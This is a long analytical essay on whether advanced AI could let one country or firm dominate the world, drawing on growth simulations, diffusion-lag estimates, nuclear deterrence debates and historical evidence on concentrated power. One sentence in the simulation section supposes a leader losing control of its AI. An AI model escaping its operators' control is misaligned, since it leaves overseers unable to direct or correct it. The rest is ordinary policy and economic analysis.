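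In every version, the lead eventually faded in about 20 per cent of runs. The share of runs in which the leader reached at least a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years ranged from 38.8 per cent (3 months, slow capital) to 62.0 per cent (24 months, fast capital). Starting from parity, a country would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival to get that far ahead. If it then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that would be ten times the rival's entire output. In the remaining runs the gap was also widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer, which most people would not call dominance.

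AI progress was self-reinforcing (*a* was positive) in 96 per cent of the hundredfold runs. Reinvestment of income in hardware drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the development flywheel alone drove the remaining two.

Sytsma warns that these percentages are not forecasts. They depend on the range chosen for *a*, which is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About five runs in eight therefore have self-reinforcing progress, and in this model every such run diverges. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative *a*. More than half of those converged, and about 5 per cent reached a hundredfold gap, compared with almost 80 per cent of the runs with a positive *a*. The simulations are good evidence that the outcome depends heavily on whether AI progress is self-reinforcing, but they don't show how likely that is.

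The upper limit of 0.50 is the product of several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that better software now doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months. He then assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite imitation.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. One option, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each.

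| | Self-reinforcing progress | No self-reinforcing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share that denial averted | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Average delay from denial in the rest | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Share that containment averted | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helps. With self-reinforcing progress, strong denial averts about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower starts while the gap is still small. But the set-up also partly explains the poor results in the first column, because even the strongest denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, which is too little to make it negative in most of the runs where it is positive. A follower who could lower *a* further, for example by sabotaging the leader's training runs, might do better.

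The model leaves out several things that could prevent dominance. It has no alliances or wars. The follower never tries harder as the gap grows, although Sytsma notes that extra effort could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model also assumes that AI always does what its operators want. A leader that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone, so the results apply only if developers have solved the problem of controlling AI.

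### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the size of economies alone. Today, rich countries' growth is roughly exponential, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up. Forethought illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which a larger economy grows faster because it is larger.

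Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and follow this formula. The larger one becomes infinite at some date, which no real economy could do, but its lead grows well before then. Halfway to that date, the larger economy is twice the size of the smaller. Nine-tenths of the way there it is six times the size, and at 99 per cent about fifty times. The gap widens without either country attacking the other or breaking any international norm.

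Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as a single unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share alone by leading in AI, much as Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Breaking off trade would hurt its economy, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. But a country whose economy might soon double every year, or even every few weeks, could decide that a temporary loss was worth accepting.

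To stop an early leader from becoming dominant, its rivals would have to combine in time. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on whether AI will produce a hegemon, points out that Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all expanded faster than their enemies could coordinate, and failed after they slowed down. By this reasoning, rivals would have plenty of time to form a coalition if the transition to superintelligence took decades, but might have none if it were very fast.

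Forethought's main doubt is whether a leader could keep its technology to itself. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph that made similar systems much easier to build. Anyone who buys access to a model can also train another model on its answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might, for example, teach the staff of a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought thinks the government might do this as part of a bloc of democracies determined to outgrow authoritarian countries, or after a small group had seized power. An ordinary American government seems much less likely to block sales to Germany.

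A winning coalition might also break up. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. A shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from splitting off.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage even after technological progress had ended and everyone else had caught up technologically. Whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take nearly all the energy is much less clear, because its rivals would have a reason to object and the means to do so.

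Forethought considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion. Its own government would also have to let this happen. If the company began with $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally estimated that such capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which is far too slow for the company to win before competitors catch up, but a later note in the essay says monthly doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first.

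### How fast do followers catch up now?

Most of the evidence on how quickly AI spreads concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these models are Chinese, so this evidence also gives a rough idea of how far China trails.

Estimates of the lag range from about three months to ten:

- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average on a broad index of capabilities, Epoch AI reported in May. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.
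- The lag is longer in some fields. The estimate of six to seven months that Tom's Hardware presented as a general gap covers only the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes clear.
- The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* adds.
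- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from training for well-known tests.

China's lag behind the United States has stayed under a year, growing slightly by some measures and shrinking by others, which doesn't look like a runaway lead. The lag may grow soon. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The estimate that the lag could reach nine months is based on these changes. They also suggest that the lag has stayed short partly because Chinese companies had access to chips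 and model outputs that the United States can restrict.

Measuring a lag in months can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the follower's score. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach that score.

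A lead of a few months matters most if progress speeds up, because the same lag then means a larger gap in capability. If software doubles in quality every six months, the rate Sytsma cites, a follower who is six months behind has software half as good as the leader's. If automated research made progress four times as fast, software would double four times in those six months, and the leader's would be sixteen times as good as the follower's. It is unsurprising, then, that when Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how long a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

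Theft could close a technology gap very quickly. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, but that China can stay competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, however. By Segal's figures for 2025, China's AI clusters had about a fifth of the total performance of America's, so China could run far fewer copies of the same model. A stolen model also goes out of date, and sooner when progress is faster. The next model might be harder to steal, because fewer people know a laboratory's secrets when AI does the research.

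### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even if one country did outgrow the rest, its rivals might still have nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that if nuclear deterrence still holds, it will significantly limit what an AI leader can impose on its nuclear-armed adversaries. If AI undermines deterrence, they said, the leader could have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others.

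The political scientist James Fearon expects deterrence to hold. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a leader could overcome it only by destroying a rival's entire arsenal in one strike or building a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate its chance of success.

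The rival would also respond, and many countermeasures don't require advanced AI. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys and choose its plans by tossing coins, which no AI could predict without more information, however intelligent it was. If new sensors could track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became perfect, a rival could smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities in advance. Fearon concedes that his argument fails if AI can control the minds of a country's leaders.

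Fearon uses North Korea to show how little size matters between nuclear powers. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail, and a hundredfold income gap would not by itself change that.

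In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could lower the cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI would still pay $1 million per missile. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, the state leading in AI could afford radar satellites that detect submar wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also destroy silos with much smaller warheads. That might reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could make political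 leaders more willing to order one.

Cheaper interceptors may not be enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes a position between these two, explains that satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are near a launch site at any moment. It estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. At Pimpale's lower price, they would cost over $160 million, to stop a missile that costs $1 million. The same fleet could stop missiles launched one at a time, but a rival could overwhelm it by firing many at once from the same place. Pimpale would answer that the interceptors only have to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, but then the defense depends on the success of that strike, which nobody can test.

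The strongest point against Fearon is that countermeasures worked in the past because weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to adapt. The essay argues that nuclear weapons will still give a threatened state time to adapt, but that only a state with its own advanced AI can use that time well. On this view, China would probably keep a working deterrent. Russia's prospects are less certain because it has a huge arsenal but almost no AI industry. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm, and they depend more on trade that an AI leader could cut off.

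A leader might be able to dominate its rivals without disarming them. It could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, or outspend a rival for decades, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Fearon's argument applies to invasion and other threats to a state's vital interests. It doesn't show that a poor nuclear power could influence the terms of world trade or stop a much richer country from claiming most of the solar system.

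## Do political systems with concentrated power make better or worse long-run decisions?

A dominant actor in AI would make decisions with very long-lasting effects, such as how fast to develop the technology and which institutions to make permanent. No past hegemon has had that much power. But governments differ widely in how concentrated their power is, and researchers have spent decades studying how those differences affect famines, wars and, above all, economic growth.

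### Why a dominant actor might choose well

Even a ruler who cares only about himself may have reason to govern well. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who monopolises theft in one territory and takes his share as taxes. People stop producing if roving bandits take whatever they make, but a stationary bandit gains when his subjects prosper, so he has a reason to keep order and pay for things that raise output. Olson called this an "encompassing interest", a stake in society so large that an actor feels much of the good and harm its own actions do.

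An actor that receives a share *s* of a benefit *B* will pay the cost *c* of providing it only if *sB* > *c*. Suppose a flood barrier would be worth 100 to a region and cost 30. A landowner who receives half the benefit would gain 50 and build the barrier, but one who receives a tenth would gain only 10 and not build it. A region of ten equal landowners may therefore go without a barrier worth more than three times its cost.

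An actor with a large share of total output also has less reason to take from others, because it bears more of the resulting loss. Suppose a policy lets an actor take 20 from everyone else but destroys 30 of total output. An actor with half the output would lose 15 and gain 20, so it would adopt the policy, while an actor with four-fifths would lose 24 for the same gain and would not.

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied similar reasoning to the world economy. He argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the system and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, some country had to keep its markets open, lend abroad in bad times and supply cash in a panic, and only a very large country had enough at stake to do so. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open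 and orderly world economy needs one dominant state.

Critics of the theory reply that the inequality doesn't require a hegemon. If three countries each received a third of the barrier's benefits, any of them would gain enough to pay for it alone, though each would prefer that another did. Ten small countries could agree to pay 3 each and receive 10 each. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that a small group of states can supply public goods together, and Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can keep cooperation going after a hegemon declines. A state strong enough to provide order can also make others pay for it, perhaps more than it is worth to them.

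The same inequality supports the argument that a lone AI developer would take more care than one of several rivals, because it would bear more of the harm from any catastrophe its own speed caused.

As Dourado explains in *An Olsonian puzzle*, Olson thought that a self-interested majority would tax people less than a stationary bandit would, so he did not conclude that dictatorship is best. The majority's interest is much more encompassing than the dictator's because its members also earn income of their own. Suppose taxes take a third of all income. A ruler who lives on taxes receives a third of any growth, so he funds only projects that raise income by at least three times their cost. A majority that keeps all the tax revenue and also earns 60 per cent of the income left after tax receives about 73 per cent of any growth, so it funds any project that returns at least 1.36 times its cost.

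### Why it might choose badly

A ruler's stake in the future lasts only as long as he expects to rule. If he collects 10 a year in tax from a workshop worth 60, he gains more by seizing it unless he expects to stay in power for more than six years. Olson thought that this incentive, together with uncertain succession, explains why autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation. A hegemon that felt secure would have less reason to plunder. This is an argument for concentrated power, but we cannot test it by studying ordinary dictatorships.

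Rulers may also want things other than revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. A ruler may refuse investments that would pay for themselves, because roads, schools and factories can help his opponents organise. Olson's bandit also needs productive subjects. If AI systems did most of the work, a ruler would still have a stake in total output, but much less in whether people were healthy or educated.

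In the selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader stays in office by keeping the support of a winning coalition, drawn from the larger group of people who have some say in who rules (the selectorate). Suppose a leader can spend 1,000 either on a public good worth 5 to every citizen or on private rewards for the coalition. A coalition of 100 would prefer the rewards, which come to 10 per member, but a coalition of 1,000 would prefer the public good, because each member's reward would be only 1. A leader with a small coalition can therefore stay in power despite bad policies, especially if the selectorate is large, because he can easily replace supporters who desert him. An army and civil service made up of AI systems could shrink the coalition to a handful of people.

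Even a ruler who wants to govern well needs accurate information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe pointed out that the more people fear a dictator, the less they dare to tell him what has gone wrong or what they think of him. Repression thus deprives him of information he needs, including who really supports him.

Concentration also removes rivals who might expose a mistake or survive it. Suppose five independent governments each have a 20 per cent chance of choosing a disastrous policy. The chance that all five do so is about 0.03 per cent, and any that choose better can serve as an example to the rest. The chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent. A single world government with the same judgement would have a 20 per cent chance of disaster and no other government to learn from. Several decision-makers are therefore safer than one when others can copy a single success, such as a good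 economic policy, but more dangerous when a single failure can harm everyone, such as the release of an engineered virus.

### The same average with a wider spread

Concentrated power might matter a great deal even if it leaves the average quality of decisions unchanged, because it can make outcomes more volatile. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compared a society to an investor who entrusts his wealth to either a few managers or many. His expected wealth is the same in both cases, but it is more volatile with few managers. If the managers are equally skilled and their results are independent, the standard deviation of their average return is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. For example, if one manager's yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average return of 25 managers has a standard deviation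 of 2 points.

Sah expected the largest difference to be between an absolute dictatorship and a system that distributes authority widely. He accepted that highly centralised societies can do very well, and gave Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and South Korea's Park Chung Hee as examples of the leaders they may get. Appointments can amplify the effect. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that managers' quality varies more over time in a centralised system, partly because one very capable person at the top improves so many of the choices below.

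Whether a wide spread of outcomes is bad depends on whether anyone can correct a bad one. For example, suppose a country could be governed in one of two ways for ten decades. The steady way is worth 50 every decade. The risky way is worth either 100 every decade or nothing, depending on a single coin toss at the start.

| | Steady government | Risky government |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change course | 500 | 1,000 or 0 (average 500) |
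| People can switch to steady government after one decade | 500 | 1,000 or 450 (average 725) |

If people can change course, the gamble is the better choice, because they can keep a good result and lose only a decade to a bad one. If they can't, the gamble has no advantage on average and carries an even chance of permanent ruin, so most people would choose the steady government, though someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent. When separate countries each take their own gamble, some will probably do well whatever happens to the others. A world government takes a single gamble for everybody, and if lock-in follows, nobody can change the result.

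### What happens when leaders die in office

Voters and plotters tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a change of leader isn't enough to show whether individual rulers affect it. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. For the 57 deaths with enough data, it compares growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth should be no larger than those at other times in the same countries.

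The changes were larger, with a variance 31 per cent above normal. Jones and Olken estimate from this that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. As a check, they moved the dates back by five or six years, and the unusual changes disappeared.

The estimated effect was 2.1 percentage points among autocrats, and it was especially strong among those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, but the sample included only about 22 of them, so Jones and Olken could easily have missed a moderate effect.

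After the deaths, growth rose in some countries and fell in others, and the average change was only −0.1 percentage points. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after him. But the average mainly compares autocrats with their autocratic successors and democrats with their democratic ones, so it can't show whether autocracy itself is good or bad for growth. The length of a leader's time in office didn't predict the change, so the results don't support the idea that rulers get worse as power corrupts them, or that long-serving rulers do better because they plan further ahead.

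In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify which leaders had been good or bad for growth. They estimated that the standard deviation of leader quality was 1.35 percentage points of growth a year in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap that was not statistically significant. The yearly fluctuations they could not attribute to a leader differed much more clearly, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points in autocracies and 2.6 in democracies. So growth is more erratic in autocracies, but the evidence that rulers are the reason is weaker than Jones and Olken's results alone suggest.

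The fluctuations also make autocrats hard to judge. If we leave aside lasting differences between countries, the weight that Easterly and Pennings's method gives to a leader's growth record is

*σ*ₗ² / (*σ*ₗ² + *σ*ₙ²/*T*),

where *σ*ₗ is the standard deviation of leader quality, *σ*ₙ is that of the yearly fluctuations, and *T* is the leader's years in office. In a democracy the weight reaches one half after about six years. In an autocracy that takes about fourteen.

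Of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete records, only 44 had an effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Lee and Park were among them, but Deng Xiaoping was not, because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most other leaders. In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produced larger errors than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Anyone who hopes for a benevolent hegemon would have to choose one before it had a record like this.

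Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested Sah's conjecture without trying to measure individual leaders. They found that growth varies more in autocracies than in democracies, from one country to another and over time within each country. Autocracies were also more likely to be among both the best and the worst performers.

In 2003, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues found that former colonies with weak limits on what a head of government could do alone had more volatile growth and worse crises, and that bad macroeconomic policies explained little of the difference. To separate the effect of institutions from that of wealth, they used death rates among early European settlers, on the theory that Europeans built more accountable governments in places where they could safely live. Critics reply that disease and the settlers' own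 education may have affected later economies directly. Many autocracies are also poor or depend on a few exports, which would make their growth volatile under any government.

### Does democracy raise growth on average?

Autocrats' results may vary more, and Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that they are also worse on average. Their data covered 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. GDP tends to dip just before a country becomes democratic, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so they controlled for each country's recent GDP. They also used a method that relies on regional waves of democratisation, which are less likely to result from one country's own economic prospects.

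All their methods gave similar results. After 25 years, a country that had become democratic was about 20 to 25 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been, or slightly less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. Democracies seemed to invest more and provide better schooling and health care, though the evidence for these channels was less clear. "Democracy" here means competitive elections and checks on the executive, and the sample included poor democracies with weak and corrupt governments.

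Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. The main method in the 2019 paper assumes that world technological progress raises income equally fast in every country. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the data for the 148 countries with long enough records. The long-run effect fell from about 21 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent, and was at best marginally significant. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, allowed the effect to differ between countries and put the average at 10 per cent. In a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt also reports that the original result is sensitive to leaving out a few observations. But Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected a different statistical bias and found substantially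 larger effects than the original paper did.

These disagreements are less surprising given how little researchers can learn from the data. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* (Doucette 2024) randomly paired the GDP histories of about 180 countries since 1800 with other countries' histories of democracy, so any connection between the two was accidental. It then added an artificial effect of democracy and checked how often the standard method detected it. The method was reliable only if democracy made countries at least 16 per cent richer. When the true effect is smaller, researchers will often miss it, and the estimates that do reach statistical significance will tend to exaggerate it.

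*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) reports that democracies have grown more slowly than autocracies since 2001, and uses colonial history, including settler death rates, to argue that democracy caused the slower growth. The objections to settler death rates as a measure of institutions apply here too.

Knutsen's *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth* (2013) found that democracy raises growth where the state is weak but not where it is strong. A hegemon with advanced AI would have an extremely strong state, so this result could remove the economic argument for making the hegemon democratic. But Doucette's simulations suggest that researchers can hardly ever use cross-country data to reliably show that democracy's effects differ between two groups of countries, even when the difference is huge.

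Taken together, this work suggests that democracy is more likely to have a modest long-run benefit than a large one, and it may have none. In *Business case for democracy* (2026), Knutsen grants that autocracies may be better at saving and building infrastructure. In *The Business Case for Democracy* (2020), he based his argument partly on stability, because democracies avoid the worst economic outcomes.

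The differences between individual rulers are large by comparison. Easterly and Pennings estimate that 25 years under an autocrat one standard deviation better than average would leave a country about 40 per cent richer than the same period under an average autocrat, while one standard deviation worse would leave it nearly 30 per cent poorer. Both gaps are larger than the 20 per cent that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to democracy. For people who can't remove their ruler, which ruler they happen to get may matter more than how autocracies perform on average.

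### Famine and bad news

Long-run average growth rates can hide terrible decisions. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. He argued that elections give a government strong reasons to prevent famine, and that newspapers warn it early about where people are going hungry. China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, is an extreme example of Wintrobe's problem. False reports from local officials led the government to believe that it had about 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

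Democracies tend to be richer and more peaceful, which must account for part of their record of avoiding famine. Researchers also disagree about whether some recent food crises in poor democracies count as famines. But India was very poor at independence in 1947, and it has since had no famine on the scale of the 1943 Bengal famine under British rule.

Sen and the economist Jean Drèze also calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had in total. India, a democracy, had done less than China to provide basic health care and nutrition. Newspapers and opposition parties are much better at punishing governments for sudden disasters than for slow ones. Democratic control of AI would have the same weakness if the harm came gradually, without a scandal that voters could blame on anyone.

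### One empire or many states

Rival states can limit a government, as can its own elections, legislatures and newspapers. The best-known evidence on rivalry is the contrast between China, which a single empire ruled for much of the past two thousand years, and Europe, which nobody reunited after Rome fell. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division was essential to the rise of modern economic growth. People with new ideas could try another ruler if one rejected them, as Columbus did after Portugal turned him down, and rulers who fell behind risked defeat.

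The economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng trace the contrast to military threats. In their model, China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to the north, which favoured a single large state. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and stayed divided. They think unity benefited China, where taxes were lower and the population grew faster in peacetime. But a unified China was also more vulnerable to occasional disasters that sharply reduced its population. They support the model with records of warfare, taxes, population and the location of capital cities. This resembles the pattern Sah predicted, except that the centralised system also did better in normal times.

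Europe's success may have had causes other than political division, such as cheap coal or access to the Americas. India was also divided for long periods and did not industrialise first, and China under the Song dynasty was one of the most inventive societies of its time. There are too few large regions to separate these explanations statistically. Europe's rivalry also brought centuries of war, which would be far more destructive among states with nuclear weapons or dangerous AI.

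A state can have few limits on its ruler but many rivals abroad, like Louis XIV's France, or strong limits at home and no equal abroad, like the United States after the Cold War. The cross-country studies of growth test only the limits at home, because every autocracy in their data had neighbours. After Mao's death, China's leaders could see that Japan, Taiwan and Singapore had grown rich, and could copy some of their policies. A world autocracy, like Bostrom's bad singleton, would have no neighbours to copy, so it might persist in a mistake for much longer than any dictatorship on record. But dictators do some of their worst harm because they fear invasion or a coup, and a secure hegemon would have less to fear. No data show which of these effects would be larger.

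### How far does the evidence reach?

Decisions about AI may have effects for centuries, but Jones and Olken measured growth over five years, and the main results on democracy cover about 25 years. A policy that raised growth for 25 years and led to a catastrophe in the hundredth year would count as a success in all these studies. The growth figures also come from countries that could try a policy, see the results and change it. These figures cover many wars and depressions but no permanent worldwide disaster, so we can't use them to tell which kind of government is better at avoiding one.

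Democratic governments may be poor at such decisions too. Future generations can't vote, and a politician who faces an election in four years gains little from a benefit that arrives decades later. Suppose a project costs 30 now and will be worth 100 in forty years. A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values that benefit at 14 today and rejects the project, while one that discounts at 1 per cent values it at 67 and goes ahead. A patient hegemon could therefore make better long-run investments than an impatient democracy, even if it received a smaller share of the benefits. It is doubtful that real autocrats are more patient, given Olson's point about insecure rulers and the lack of any link between long tenure and better growth in Jones and Olken's data.

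The evidence about how widely outcomes vary applies to AI better than the evidence about average outcomes. Democracy's average advantage may come from schooling, health care and investment, which could matter much less in an economy that runs on AI. Sah's argument requires only that decision-makers are fallible and that their errors are partly independent, and a hegemon reduces the number of independent decisions in any kind of economy. A hegemon could regain some protection against error by giving real power to courts, legislatures or member states that are free to disagree with it, but only for as long as it could not overrule them.

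## What have dominant states and firms done with their position?

A few states and firms have faced fewer checks than most governments in the cross-country data, at least within their own borders or industry. Their decisions are good evidence about hegemons if the actor faced little effective check, the effects lasted for decades, and people at the time knew of a better option. The third condition excludes mistakes that nobody could have avoided, and is close to the standard that Liebowitz and Margolis apply to markets. For good decisions, the equivalent condition is that the actor turned down a worse option that would have served its interests.

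Almost no case fully meets all these conditions. Britain had the dominant navy in the nineteenth century but could not search French ships without French consent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1946, but it could not have occupied the Soviet Union.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The political scientist Christopher Fettweis (2023), in *The Pursuit of Dominance*, surveys the strategies of six superpowers: Rome, Tang China, the Mongols, the Ottomans, imperial Spain and Britain. He chose states that had no equal rival, had fairly safe homelands, and are documented well enough for historians to follow their choices. A state that ruined itself trying to become dominant would not qualify. *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers* (Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues, 2025) covers 29 empires, but only ones that controlled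 more than 1.2 million square miles. Samples like these consist of states that succeeded in becoming powerful, so they make powerful states look more competent than they were on average.

Historians' interest in disasters has the opposite effect, making dominant states look worse than they were. Fettweis notes that sources on Hadrian and Antoninus Pius, who ruled Rome at its peak from 117 to 161, are thin because their peaceful reigns gave chroniclers little to write about. If dominant states made good and bad decisions equally often, but chroniclers recorded 80 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones, 80 per cent of the recorded decisions would be bad.

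Dominant states also write much of the history. No Carthaginian account of the wars with Rome survives, and the British long remembered their campaign against the slave trade better than the century in which they had led the trade.

Researchers add a further bias when they choose cases because of how they turned out. The political scientist Graham Allison collected sixteen rivalries between a rising and a ruling power, twelve of which ended in war. But the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which summarises them, also lists other cases that might be added, and each addition would change the proportion. The cases below are included because they are famous and well studied. They can show how a dominant actor comes to choose well or badly, but not how often it does either.

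### Ming China and the sea

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven expeditions to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first fleet carried about 27,000 people, far more than any European state could have sent. The court then ended the voyages. It also kept the dynasty founder's 1371 ban on private overseas trade, with varying severity, until it opened a port in Fujian to Chinese merchants in 1567.

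Historians are cautious about the popular claim that China lost its lead over Europe through one bad decision. They are especially cautious about the Ming voyages, which were very expensive and served mainly diplomacy and prestige. Many officials advised the emperor to stop them. China also faced a serious threat on land, where a Mongol army captured the emperor in 1449. Spending the money on the northern frontier may well have been the better choice.

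The ban on private trade is better evidence of harm. Coastal merchants had no say in it, and many turned to smuggling. By the middle of the sixteenth century, armed bands, many of them Chinese, were raiding the coast. Some officials argued that legal trade would turn pirates back into merchants, so the court knew of an alternative. The raids were declining by the time the court opened the port, but military campaigns had also weakened the pirates, so the effect of the new policy is hard to isolate. Because of smuggling, the ban also stopped much less trade than it prohibited. Still, one court could outlaw private trade across a whole empire, which no European ruler could have done for Europe.

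The surviving record of Zheng He's voyages is slanted, because he was a eunuch and the scholar-officials who wrote the dynasty's history were rivals of the court eunuchs. Most of the official records of the voyages have disappeared.

### The Great Leap Forward famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 meets the conditions more fully. Mao Zedong's government had powerful rivals abroad but no effective opposition at home. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of rapid industrialisation and collective farming. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts. That autumn the government took more grain from many villages than they could spare. It also barred the villagers from storing grain privately, trading it or moving elsewhere.

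Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. They calculate that after the government took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent high mortality. People starved because this food was very unevenly distributed. Death rates were higher in the regions that produced more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

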